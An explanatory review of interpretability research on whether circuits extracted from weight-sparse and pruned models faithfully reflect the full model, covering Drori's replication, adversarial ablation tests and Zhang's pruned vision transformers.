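To test whether people could understand the neurons, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of them from the text that activated them most. The language model then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicts the stories equally well and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for neurons in a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the improvement came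 from the limit on activity rather than the extra width.

Small circuits were also enough for individual predictions. After the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons active, and 20% without those 11. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95%, with a median of 12. These counts aren't comparable with the sizes of the circuits of Gao and colleagues, which have to work for a whole task and include every weight between their nodes. A neuron in this model can read from and write to all 256 residual channels, so a list of 12 neurons leaves thousands of weights unexplained.

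Because the neurons were known, Korznikov and colleagues could directly compare two popular tools, the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder. The autoencoder here learns to reconstruct a block's output, while the transcoder learns to predict that output from the block's input. They gave each tool as many features as the block has neurons, then compared every neuron's output weights with the closest feature. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder therefore recovered the neurons better, but neither tool recovered them fully, even in a model whose output has exactly the structure that autoencoders assume.

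In a second experiment, they trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks with 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed four unrelated functions, including one for parts of the body and one for expressions of time. Its activity alone would suggest that it has no clear function, although the sparse block has a separate neuron for each.

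## A replication that tests whether extracted circuits are faithful

A circuit is faithful to the degree that it works the way the whole model does. Matching the model's answers on the test data is not enough, because a circuit can give the right answers without computing them the way the model does. Some researchers use a weaker definition, such as the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on the task.

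Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits can do their tasks without the rest of the model, and that the model does badly without them. Neither result shows that a node does the same job in the circuit as in the full model. Jacob Drori, a researcher in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, compared how nodes behave in the two in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

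### What the replication confirms

Drori trained three weight-sparse transformers and a dense one, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. Between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero in the sparse models. The training and the search for circuits followed Gao and colleagues closely, except that the search set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average. It looked for circuits for three tasks:

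| Task | Example | What the model has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | "he" or "she", to match the name |
| Indirect object | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her" | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
| Question mark | "why do you want that key?" | a question mark or a full stop |

On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Counting edges favours sparse models, but Drori counted nodes, so that doesn't explain the smaller circuits. The comparison is still rough, because Drori did not match the models' numbers of nonzero weights, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 million.

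The circuits also looked interpretable. In one for the indirect-object task, an attention head attends most strongly to the start of the sentence, where the first name is. The values it collects there differ for male and female names, and a female name lowers the score for "him". The circuit for question marks also uses word order. Its attention head has positive values for question words such as "do" and negative values for pronouns such as "you". The head attends more to whichever comes first, so "do you" produces a positive result and "you do" a negative one.

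Drori read these activations from the pruned model, in which every node outside the circuit is set to zero. The activations therefore show how the circuit works on its own, and Drori found four reasons to doubt that the full model works the same way.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori first changed the pronoun task so that the required next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, because no story follows it. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of about 95% over the whole vocabulary. For the real pronouns, about 10 nodes were enough to reach a similar loss.

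The search can do this because it has so many subsets to choose from. A network with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30 nodes. Choosing among that many is a kind of training, even though the search doesn't change any weights. Béna and Goodman's warning about masks on random networks applies here too.

Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes. A circuit far smaller than those the search finds for arbitrary rules is more likely to reflect something the model learned, so nonsense tasks could serve as a baseline, much as shuffled networks do for the n-cut. But a single nonsense task is a weak baseline, and this one may be unusually hard, since the circuit has to favour two words that rarely appear in that position as well as link them to the name.

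### A missing attention pattern

One of the pronoun circuits uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes for the head, so every token gets the same score and the softmax spreads attention evenly. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else, so the average over all tokens contains little besides the name.

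The two mechanisms would respond differently to a longer sentence. Suppose a value node is 7 at the name and 0 at the other tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly returns 1 in a sentence of seven tokens, but only 0.1 in a sentence of 70. A head that gives the name 90% of its attention returns 6.3 in both. Someone who studied only the circuit would expect the signal to fade as the sentence grows, although the full model has a mechanism that could prevent this.

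Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also averages over the text, but in that case the full model made the predicted mistakes, so averaging was part of the full model's own method.

### Nodes that change their role

Drori also compared the activations of single nodes before and after pruning. One node in an indirect-object circuit is positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Removing a single input could explain the change. If the original node is 1 on male names and 0 on female names, and one of its inputs adds 1 on every name, removing that input leaves 0 and −1. The difference between male and female names stays the same, so this change may be fairly harmless.

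Two other examples are more serious. At the end of the sentence, a second node in the same circuit indicates the gender of the first name and lowers the score for "him" accordingly. In the original model, the node's activation at that point doesn't depend on the first name. In a question-mark circuit, one node separates questions from statements, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question. So neither node can have the same role in the original model as it has in the circuit.

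### Circuits that follow the wrong rule

For the fourth test, Drori searched for indirect-object circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of them. One is to choose the pronoun that matches the first name, and the other is to choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her".

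The full model was right 89% of the time on names of different genders and 81% of the time on names of the same gender. If it had relied on the second rule, it would have got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. The drop of eight percentage points could mean that the second rule has some influence, but the model must mainly use the first.

Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, so they implemented only the wrong rule. Others did much better with the same settings.

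Adding same-gender sentences to the search would prevent this error, since the wrong rule would no longer reach the target loss. But an analyst can only add the right examples after thinking of the alternative rule. The share of runs that failed is specific to this experiment. Drori tuned the settings once and used them for every run, so an unlucky choice of settings may have affected them all.

### Cancellation and amplification

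A search that removes many nodes at once can drop nodes that matter if their effects cancel. Suppose three nodes add 2, 5 and −5 to the score for "him", for a total of 2. Removing the last two leaves the score at 2, so a search that is penalized for every node it keeps will drop both. But removing only the second node would lower the score to −3, and removing only the third would raise it to 7. Both nodes affect the score, and on other sentences their effects may not cancel.

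The search can also break a cancellation to get a higher score, by keeping the node that adds 5 and dropping the one that subtracts 5. A commenter on Drori's post argues that in a large enough network this can produce almost any result with very few nodes. It could explain both the nonsense circuit and how a node acquires a new role. If two of a node's inputs carry the first name's gender with opposite signs, the node's activation doesn't depend on gender until the search removes one of them.

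Drori identified a second mechanism, involving the normalization before the final scores. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so dividing by its overall size now enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to a channel that favours the right word, and the overall size is 1, so the channel's value after normalization is 5/1 = 5. If the search keeps only two of these nodes, the channel falls to 0.2. If the overall size also falls to 0.04, normalization brings the value back to 0.2/0.04 = 5. The circuit then looks sufficient, although its two nodes supply only 4% of the signal in the full model.

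To prevent this, Drori ran the full model first, saved the numbers by which it divided the channels, and reused them in the pruned model. With these scales frozen, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss, so amplification was a good part of the reason the earlier circuits were so small.

Freezing the scales didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved results on same-gender sentences in the model with 3,072 channels, but results got worse in the model with 1,024 channels. Drori still considers freezing the right choice and suggests the tuned settings may have been unlucky for the smaller model. Another possible reason is that freezing doesn't address cancellation.

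### Zero or average

Setting removed nodes to zero usually gave Drori much smaller circuits than setting them to their average. Drori later doubted the choice to use zero, because averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter reports that averages generally gave smaller circuits, so the effect seems to depend on details of the model or the search.

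In a discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, one participant argues that the value used to replace a node determines what the circuit has to do. An average over sentences from the task preserves what those sentences share, such as that a pronoun comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the pronouns. If nodes are replaced with zeros, the circuit also has to predict that a pronoun comes next. The participants agree that an average over general text, which Gao and colleagues use, should behave much like zero. Drori's circuits don't fit this well, since about 10 nodes were enough with zeros.

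Some circuits work only under the kind of ablation that the search used. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains language models to concentrate a behaviour in a few connections. It finds the circuits by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. When averages were used instead, accuracy on a task about documenting code fell to zero for a 64-edge circuit in one model and a 512-edge circuit in another. A 512-edge circuit in a third model still had 92% accuracy. Circuits that worked under several kinds of ablation generally contained most of the network's connections.

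So it's uncertain how far Drori's findings apply to the original circuits. Fixing nodes at their average values should shrink the residual stream less than fixing them at zero, which would reduce the amplification. But it doesn't prevent cancellation, because the search can still select which nodes to fix.

### Random and adversarial ablation

If the nodes outside a circuit don't matter, it should make no difference which of them are switched on. The usual search checks only the case where they are all off. Commenters on Drori's post propose switching off random subsets instead, or using an adversary, a second search that switches nodes outside the circuit on or off to make the loss as high as possible. In the example with contributions of 2, 5 and −5, the adversary would restore only the −5. The score would then drop to −3, which would show that the circuit had left out something important.

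Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a dense 67-million-parameter model into thousands of simple parts, each of which reads one combination of channels and writes another. They then searched for the parts the model needs to predict "her" after "The princess lost".

| Search | Parts kept | Probability of "her", others off | Probability of "her", adversary chooses |
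|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | all | 0.586 | – |
| All other parts off | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts were easy to interpret. One route carried the femaleness of "princess" forward, and another detected that a pronoun was likely after the verb. But the six parts also gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did. This is a reason for suspicion, because such a circuit may lack the parts that favour other words, which also contribute to the model's prediction. Random ablation alone did not solve the problem, since the 14-part circuit it produced also fell below a probability of 0.0005 against the adversary.

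A second case allowed a direct comparison with the full model, which gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "<u,v". Removing certain attention parts in one layer lowered this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same parts from the circuit. With everything outside the circuit turned off, the probability stayed close to 1, wrongly suggesting that the parts were unnecessary. When the adversary chose what to turn off outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

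An adversary with too much freedom can also break a faithful circuit, by combining small effects that would never occur together in practice. The commenter who proposes the method therefore makes the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of examples, so that it can't tailor the set to each example.

The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of the whole model, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave a divergence of about 67. They argue that a decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but the analyst then has to decide how strong an attack should count. Their model was dense, so the results don't show how large the sparse circuits would become under the same test.

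### The response so far

Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and they still write in the abstract of the ICML version that they validate their circuits "with considerable rigor". Drori's criticism doesn't affect some of their evidence. For example, the bracket mistakes occurred in the full model, where no search had removed anything. The evidence that each circuit is sufficient is weaker, because Drori's wrong-rule circuits passed the same test, with the same target loss of 0.15.

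Drori also tried to measure faithfulness directly, by checking how many of the model's 20 or so most important nodes each circuit contained. A node counted as important if removing it alone raised the loss on the task. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and seemed to do little more than keep other activations in their usual range, like a constant bias, so Drori was not convinced that a faithful circuit has to include them.

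Another test is whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found large gaps between the two on the indirect-object task, even after replacing the removed components with constants chosen to match the full model's predictions as closely as possible. On a set of science questions, a gap remained even though errors made up 38% of the examples in the search. A circuit can therefore agree with the model where the model is right and still miss the cause of the model's errors.

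Models may also have several ways of producing the same answer. Korznikov and colleagues tested 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in their models with sparse activations. On their own, 14 of the circuits kept at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word. Removing the circuit reduced the probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, much of the probability survived because different neurons supported the same word, so a description of such a circuit can be accurate but incomplete.

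Drori expected fewer problems with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, because the methods that simplify them do not directly optimise task loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found a different problem with cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to build such graphs. These transcoders learn features that can write to several later layers at once. In a small Boolean model with a known structure, a transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones, leaving out the intermediate steps.

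### The full network and the extracted circuit

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A zero weight in the trained model stays zero after the search, and the nonzero weights inside a circuit are real connections in the full model. A connection can be missing from a circuit either because its weight is zero or because the search removed a node that the full model still uses.

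We can't conclude that a path is missing from the full model just because it is missing from an extracted circuit. In Drori's pronoun circuit, nothing connects the words to the choice of where the head attends, but in the full model that choice clearly depends on them. An analyst has to check claims about dependence against the full network's weights and the links that normalization and attention create, and claims about what a node represents against its activations in the full model.

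*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids this problem by removing a single weight from the complete model, which can't create a convenient combination of missing nodes. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect had a short description that reliably predicted when they mattered. The method can instead underestimate a weight's importance when another weight does the same job.

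The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits needs another test, because both studies measured circuit size with a search that rewards leaving nodes out. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. The circuits would probably get larger in both kinds of model, and the sparse models' advantage could shrink or grow.

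## Pruned vision transformers compared with a finetuned control

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a preprint by Siyu Zhang, makes a comparison much like the one Drori proposed, but for two vision transformers trained to classify labelled images. Its latest version measures the modularity of the weights and the size of the circuits in the same models. Pruning made the weights clearly more modular but did not make the circuits smaller.

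### A control for the retraining

The main model, DeiT-III B/16, cuts an image into 196 patches, treats them much as a language model treats tokens, and assigns the image to one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhang pruned it with a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ measures how strongly input j is active over a sample of images. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 therefore outranks a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights into each unit, and the main comparisons use models that lost 70% or 90% of their weights.

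Zhang then trained the pruned models for two more passes over the ImageNet training images, some on the labels and others on the unpruned model's predictions (distillation). Either kind of training can change a model in ways unrelated to the missing weights, so Zhang gave the unpruned model the same extra training on labels as a control. Distillation needs no separate control, because the unpruned model already matches its own predictions.

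| | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| How well single units separate classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Score of pixel-importance maps | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |
| Modularity gap over shuffled weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The finetuned control changes how to interpret two rows. The second row scores the units in the last block that matter most to each class. A unit scores 1 if its activity perfectly separates images of the class from other images, and 0.5 if it doesn't separate them at all. The pruned model scores lower than the original, but the control scores lower still. In the second transformer, DeiT-B, the pruned model scores slightly lower than the control, so pruning has no consistent effect on this measure.

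The third row concerns maps that rank an image's pixels by their importance to the answer. The test adds pixels to a blank image in that order and averages the probability of the predicted class. The pruned model scores higher than the original but lower than the control. Finetuning raised the model's confidence, measured as its average probability for the predicted class, from 0.775 to 0.889, and a more confident model scores higher even if its maps are no better. Dividing by confidence gives the three models scores of 0.770, 0.790 and 0.766. An earlier version of the preprint, which lacked the control, had suggested that light pruning might improve the maps slightly.

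### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes, chosen by hand to cover groups such as birds, vehicles and food. The circuit for "pizza", for example, has to reproduce whether the model answers "pizza" or something else. The search resembles the one Gao and colleagues used. The model has 74,160 nodes, of much the same kinds as theirs, except that the query, key and value of an attention head are each a single node.

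The circuits have to match the model's own decisions, because searching for circuits that match the labels can find rules the model doesn't follow. Zhang demonstrated this with a task like Drori's nonsense task, in which a circuit had to output one class for images of an unrelated class. Circuits in the dense model did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images, using 19% of the nodes.

Zhang's search limits normalization to prevent the amplification that Drori found. DeiT-III uses LayerNorm, which divides by the standard deviation across channels. In Zhang's search, LayerNorm divides by the larger of the current standard deviation and the full model's standard deviation for the same image. If removing nodes lowers the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, the circuit still divides by 1, so the remaining signals don't become five times larger. Fixing the standard deviation at the full model's value,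 as Drori did, sometimes caused numerical overflow during training, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

The limit mattered most for the dense model. When Zhang froze the normalization in circuits that had been trained on labels without the limit, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and by 11.3 in the model with 90% of its weights removed. A comparison that allowed amplification would therefore have favoured the dense model. The limit also means that the circuits take some numbers from the full model and can't run without it.

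The remaining difficulty is that a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate. Zhang compares circuits at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model answers "pizza" for 30 of 100 images, a circuit that never answers "pizza" agrees with it on 70. The agreement expected by chance is also 70%, so κ is 0. Raw agreement would overrate circuits in the 90%-pruned models, which often fail to recognise a class.

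For each class, Zhang took the lowest κ that any of the compared models' circuits reached, then removed the lowest-ranked nodes from each circuit until it was as small as possible while still reaching that value. The average κ was 0.69. If chance agreement is 50%, the circuit agrees with its model on about 85% of the images.

### More modular weights, equally large circuits

Zhang measured modularity by applying the clustering method of Filan and colleagues to each of the 12 MLP blocks separately, with 12 clusters per block. The modularity gap is the average n-cut of 20 shuffled copies of the weights minus the n-cut of the real weights, so a larger gap means the real weights divide into groups more cleanly than expected by chance.

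| Model | Modularity gap | Circuit size, share of nodes | Nodes shared by at least 90% of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.55 | +0.57 points | 2.8% |
| 70% pruned, trained on labels | 0.54 | +0.75 points | 2.9% |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 1.03 | +0.84 points | 3.1% |
| 90% pruned, trained on labels | 1.03 | +0.72 points | 3.1% |

The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%, while the circuits grew slightly, from 15.0% of the nodes to between 15.6% and 15.9%. The classes' circuits shared at least as many nodes as before, whereas separating the classes into their own parts of the network should also have reduced this sharing. In the dense model, related classes, such as two kinds of bird, had slightly more similar circuits than unrelated ones, and pruning hardly changed this difference.

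These results are compatible because the modularity gap describes the weights inside one MLP block at a time, while a class decision passes through all 12 blocks and the attention between them. The decision can therefore draw on many clusters in every block, even if each block divides cleanly.

The increase in modularity is also less impressive than it sounds, because some of it may come from tiny clusters that matter little to anyone studying the model. With 12 clusters, the n-cut is a sum of 12 terms between 0 and 1, so splitting off one tiny, nearly isolated cluster can lower it by almost 1. In the dense model, 20% of the clusters contained less than 1% of their block's nodes, compared with about 40% in the pruned models. Together, these small clusters never held more than 1.5% of the nodes.

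Zhang also shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, which keeps the pruning pattern. The gap against these copies was 0.33 in models that had lost anywhere from 10% to 70% of their weights. The increase up to 70% must therefore come mainly from where connections survive, not from how large the surviving weights are. Wanda favours strongly active inputs, so part of the gap may reflect how many connections each input has left, which ordinary shuffling evens out.

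The small increase in circuit size is harder to interpret, because finetuning alone accounts for about 0.24 points of it and pruned models are more fragile. In DeiT-B, replacing a random tenth of the nodes with their averages left the dense model with 58% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned model with 35%, and the 90%-pruned model with 7%. A circuit in a fragile model may need extra nodes just to keep working under ablation.

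Zhang checked this by replacing removed nodes with their activations on an image from another class. On 20 classes, the circuits of the 70%-pruned model were still 1.09 points larger than the dense model's, but those of the 90%-pruned model were only 0.18 points larger, a difference that could be due to chance. Pruning to 70% also did not seem to spread information about a class over more units. In the early blocks, a simple readout from the eight most informative units recognised a class about as well in the 70%-pruned model as in the finetuned control.

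Seemingly minor choices in the search can change the results by more than any of these differences. When each training pass showed the images of the class before the others, the 90%-pruned model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. When the images were shuffled, the gap on the same 20 classes was 1.46 points. Without the limit on normalization, the pruned models' circuits looked slightly smaller than the dense model's, but these differences could also be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that pruning did not make the circuits much smaller, but weaker evidence that it made them larger.

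### Fewer weights without a simpler circuit

The pruned models' circuits look much simpler than the dense model's when measured by number of weights. They have about a third as many at 70% sparsity and about a ninth as many at 90%.

Most of this reduction follows from pruning thinning out connections throughout the model. A circuit in the dense model holds 22.8% of the weights on average. If pruning removed 70% of all weights evenly and the circuit kept the same nodes, it would hold 22.8% × 0.3 = 6.8% of the dense model's weights, which is 3.3 times fewer. At 90% sparsity it would hold 10 times fewer. The same would happen to a randomly chosen set of nodes.

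The measured reductions are a little smaller than this because the pruned circuits contain a slightly larger share of the surviving weights. The search produced no reduction beyond that from pruning. The 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues report is also measured in edges.

Fewer connections could still save a reader some work, because each node has fewer inputs to check. But a circuit with 15% of the nodes has about 11,000 nodes and, even at 90% sparsity, roughly 2 million weights. By comparison, the string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues has 12 nodes.

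### Putting the missing weights back

A search that picked nodes more or less arbitrarily might also find no difference between dense and pruned models. To rule this out, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without retraining and then, one class at a time, restored deleted weights that connected nodes in that class's circuit. The weights restored for each class made up about 3.6% of the weights in the transformer blocks.

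This raised average accuracy on the class from 70% to 84% and undid 93% of the damage. Zhang measured this on images that the circuit search had not used. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Restoring weights between randomly chosen nodes undid at most 22%, while restoring those in other classes' circuits undid more, as one would expect if circuits share nodes.

The circuits might have done well only because they contain weights that Wanda had ranked just below the cut-off. Zhang therefore compared weights inside and outside each circuit that came from the same layers and had similar pruning scores. The weights inside undid 94% of the damage, and those outside undid 8%. When Zhang deleted the smallest weights instead of using Wanda, the figures were 81% and 6%. With both pruning methods, the weights inside undid more damage for all 100 classes. DeiT-B gave similar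 results under Wanda, with 79% for weights inside and 13% for those outside.

Accuracy on "pizza" would also recover if the model labeled every image "pizza". Two methods that chose weights by their gradients in the pruned model had much the same effect, raising the share of images from other classes that the model assigned to the class by 60 to 88 percentage points. Restoring the class's circuit raised this share by only 0.1 points, and accuracy on other classes improved. The best alternative that needed no circuit recalculated Wanda's scores using only images of the class, and it undid 65% of the damage.

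The restoration test is therefore evidence that the search finds weights that a particular class depends on more than on other weights, though it doesn't show what those weights compute. The test uses a working network in which no node is held at an average, so it avoids some of Drori's objections to circuits tested only under ablation.

The test also doesn't show that the circuits are as small as possible. With twice the penalty per node, the search found circuits in the dense model that reached the same κ using a share of the nodes about 7 percentage points smaller. The choice of nodes isn't unique either, since two searches for the same class can find circuits of the same size that share only about four fifths of their nodes. The test used circuits from the dense model, so the evidence that the search is accurate in pruned models has to come from the other checks.

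### Earlier studies of single units

Zhang's result agrees with older work on the units of pruned classifiers. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret by removing distractions, harder to interpret by forcing the remaining weights to do more, or neither. They pruned ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by 20% at a time.

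Their measure, network dissection, uses images in which people have marked the pixels that show a certain colour, texture, object or scene. It takes the region where a unit is most active and compares it with the marked region:

overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them).

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.05. For example, if a unit is active on 100 pixels, a dog covers 200, and 50 pixels are in both, the overlap is 50/250 = 0.2. This standard is generous because a unit can meet it while missing most of the dog.

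Among 2,048 units in the later layers, the number that were interpretable stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that, both accuracy and the number of interpretable units declined. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. Frankle and Bau concluded that the weights a network doesn't need for accuracy neither increase nor reduce this kind of interpretability.

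von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, came to a similar result with GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. Their score takes the images that activate a unit most and least and estimates how easily someone could use them to predict whether the unit responds strongly to a new image. Its correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092.

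This is weak evidence about transparency, because the score also stayed high in networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mostly distinguishes colours. Its units would be predictable, but they wouldn't help anyone understand how a network recognises dogs, because this one couldn't recognise them. To check whether extra training explained the pruned networks' gains in accuracy, they trained an unpruned network for 50 extra rounds, but they don't describe the same check for interpretability.

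Neither study looked at how the units work together. The connections between units could have become much easier to follow even if the number of interpretable units stayed the same. Zhang tested this possibility using circuits, at least for the number of nodes involved in a decision, and found no gain either.

### Whether training can do what pruning cannot

Zhang suggests that training under a limit on weights can organize a computation around the few connections available, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation already organized without that limit. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in sparse models and Zhang did not. Drori's replication gives this explanation some support, because most of its sparse models' circuits were smaller even when counted in nodes.

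Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried something in between. They took language models that had already learned with dense attention and continued their training with a penalty on attention links. A gate between tokens i and j opens with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ),

where q and k are the query and key and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the attention between the two tokens to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target. If the loss is below the target, the penalty on gates gains weight, and if the loss is above it, the penalty loses weight.

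GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Their losses rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B. For some tasks, the circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components than in the original models. In a test of copying a sequence of letters, most of GPT-2's remaining heads attended to an earlier token at a fixed distance, a pattern researchers already associate with copying.

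So a model can apparently reorganize after dense training if a sparsity penalty guides the change. But this is a different kind of sparsity, because the weight matrices stay dense and the gates open and close depending on the text. We therefore can't infer from a closed gate what the model could do with another text. Draye and colleagues also compared their models with the originals, not with models given the same further training without the penalty. Zhang's results show how much such a control can matter, at least in image classifiers.

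Other results suggest that the division between training and pruning is too simple. Yan and colleagues obtained compact circuits by factorizing existing dense matrices. One version of their method used only the weights, without running the model on any text, and its units were still useful for extracting circuits. The method creates new units, whereas Wanda has to keep the existing ones. New units may help if a model's functions lie in directions that mix many of the existing units, as in some of Saha and colleagues' networks.

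Pruning can also reorganize a network if enough training goes with it. In Patil and colleagues' networks for logic functions, pruning and retraining in many small steps produced modules that matched the task, though low learning rates often left this structure hidden. Zhang's models trained for only two passes through the data, at a low learning rate and with the set of pruned connections fixed. This may be enough to recover accuracy but not to find a different solution. Frankle and Bau gave their networks more room to change by resetting the surviving weights to values from early in training. The units became no more interpretable, but Frankle and Bau did not look for circuits or compare this procedure with ordinary finetuning.

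The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to test the hypothesis. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues kept one weight in 1,000, while Zhang's kept at least one in 10 and still lost about 22 percentage points of accuracy. Choosing between two kinds of quotation mark is also much simpler than recognising a pizza in a photograph, so there may be a small circuit for the first task but not for the second. Both of Zhang's models learned from labels, and models trained on images without labels may behave differently.

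A direct test would be to train one vision transformer with few weights from the start, prune a dense one to the same number of weights, and compare their circuits at equal accuracy and equal κ. A third model, pruned gradually and retrained for much longer, would show whether sparsity must be present from the start or whether two passes were too few.
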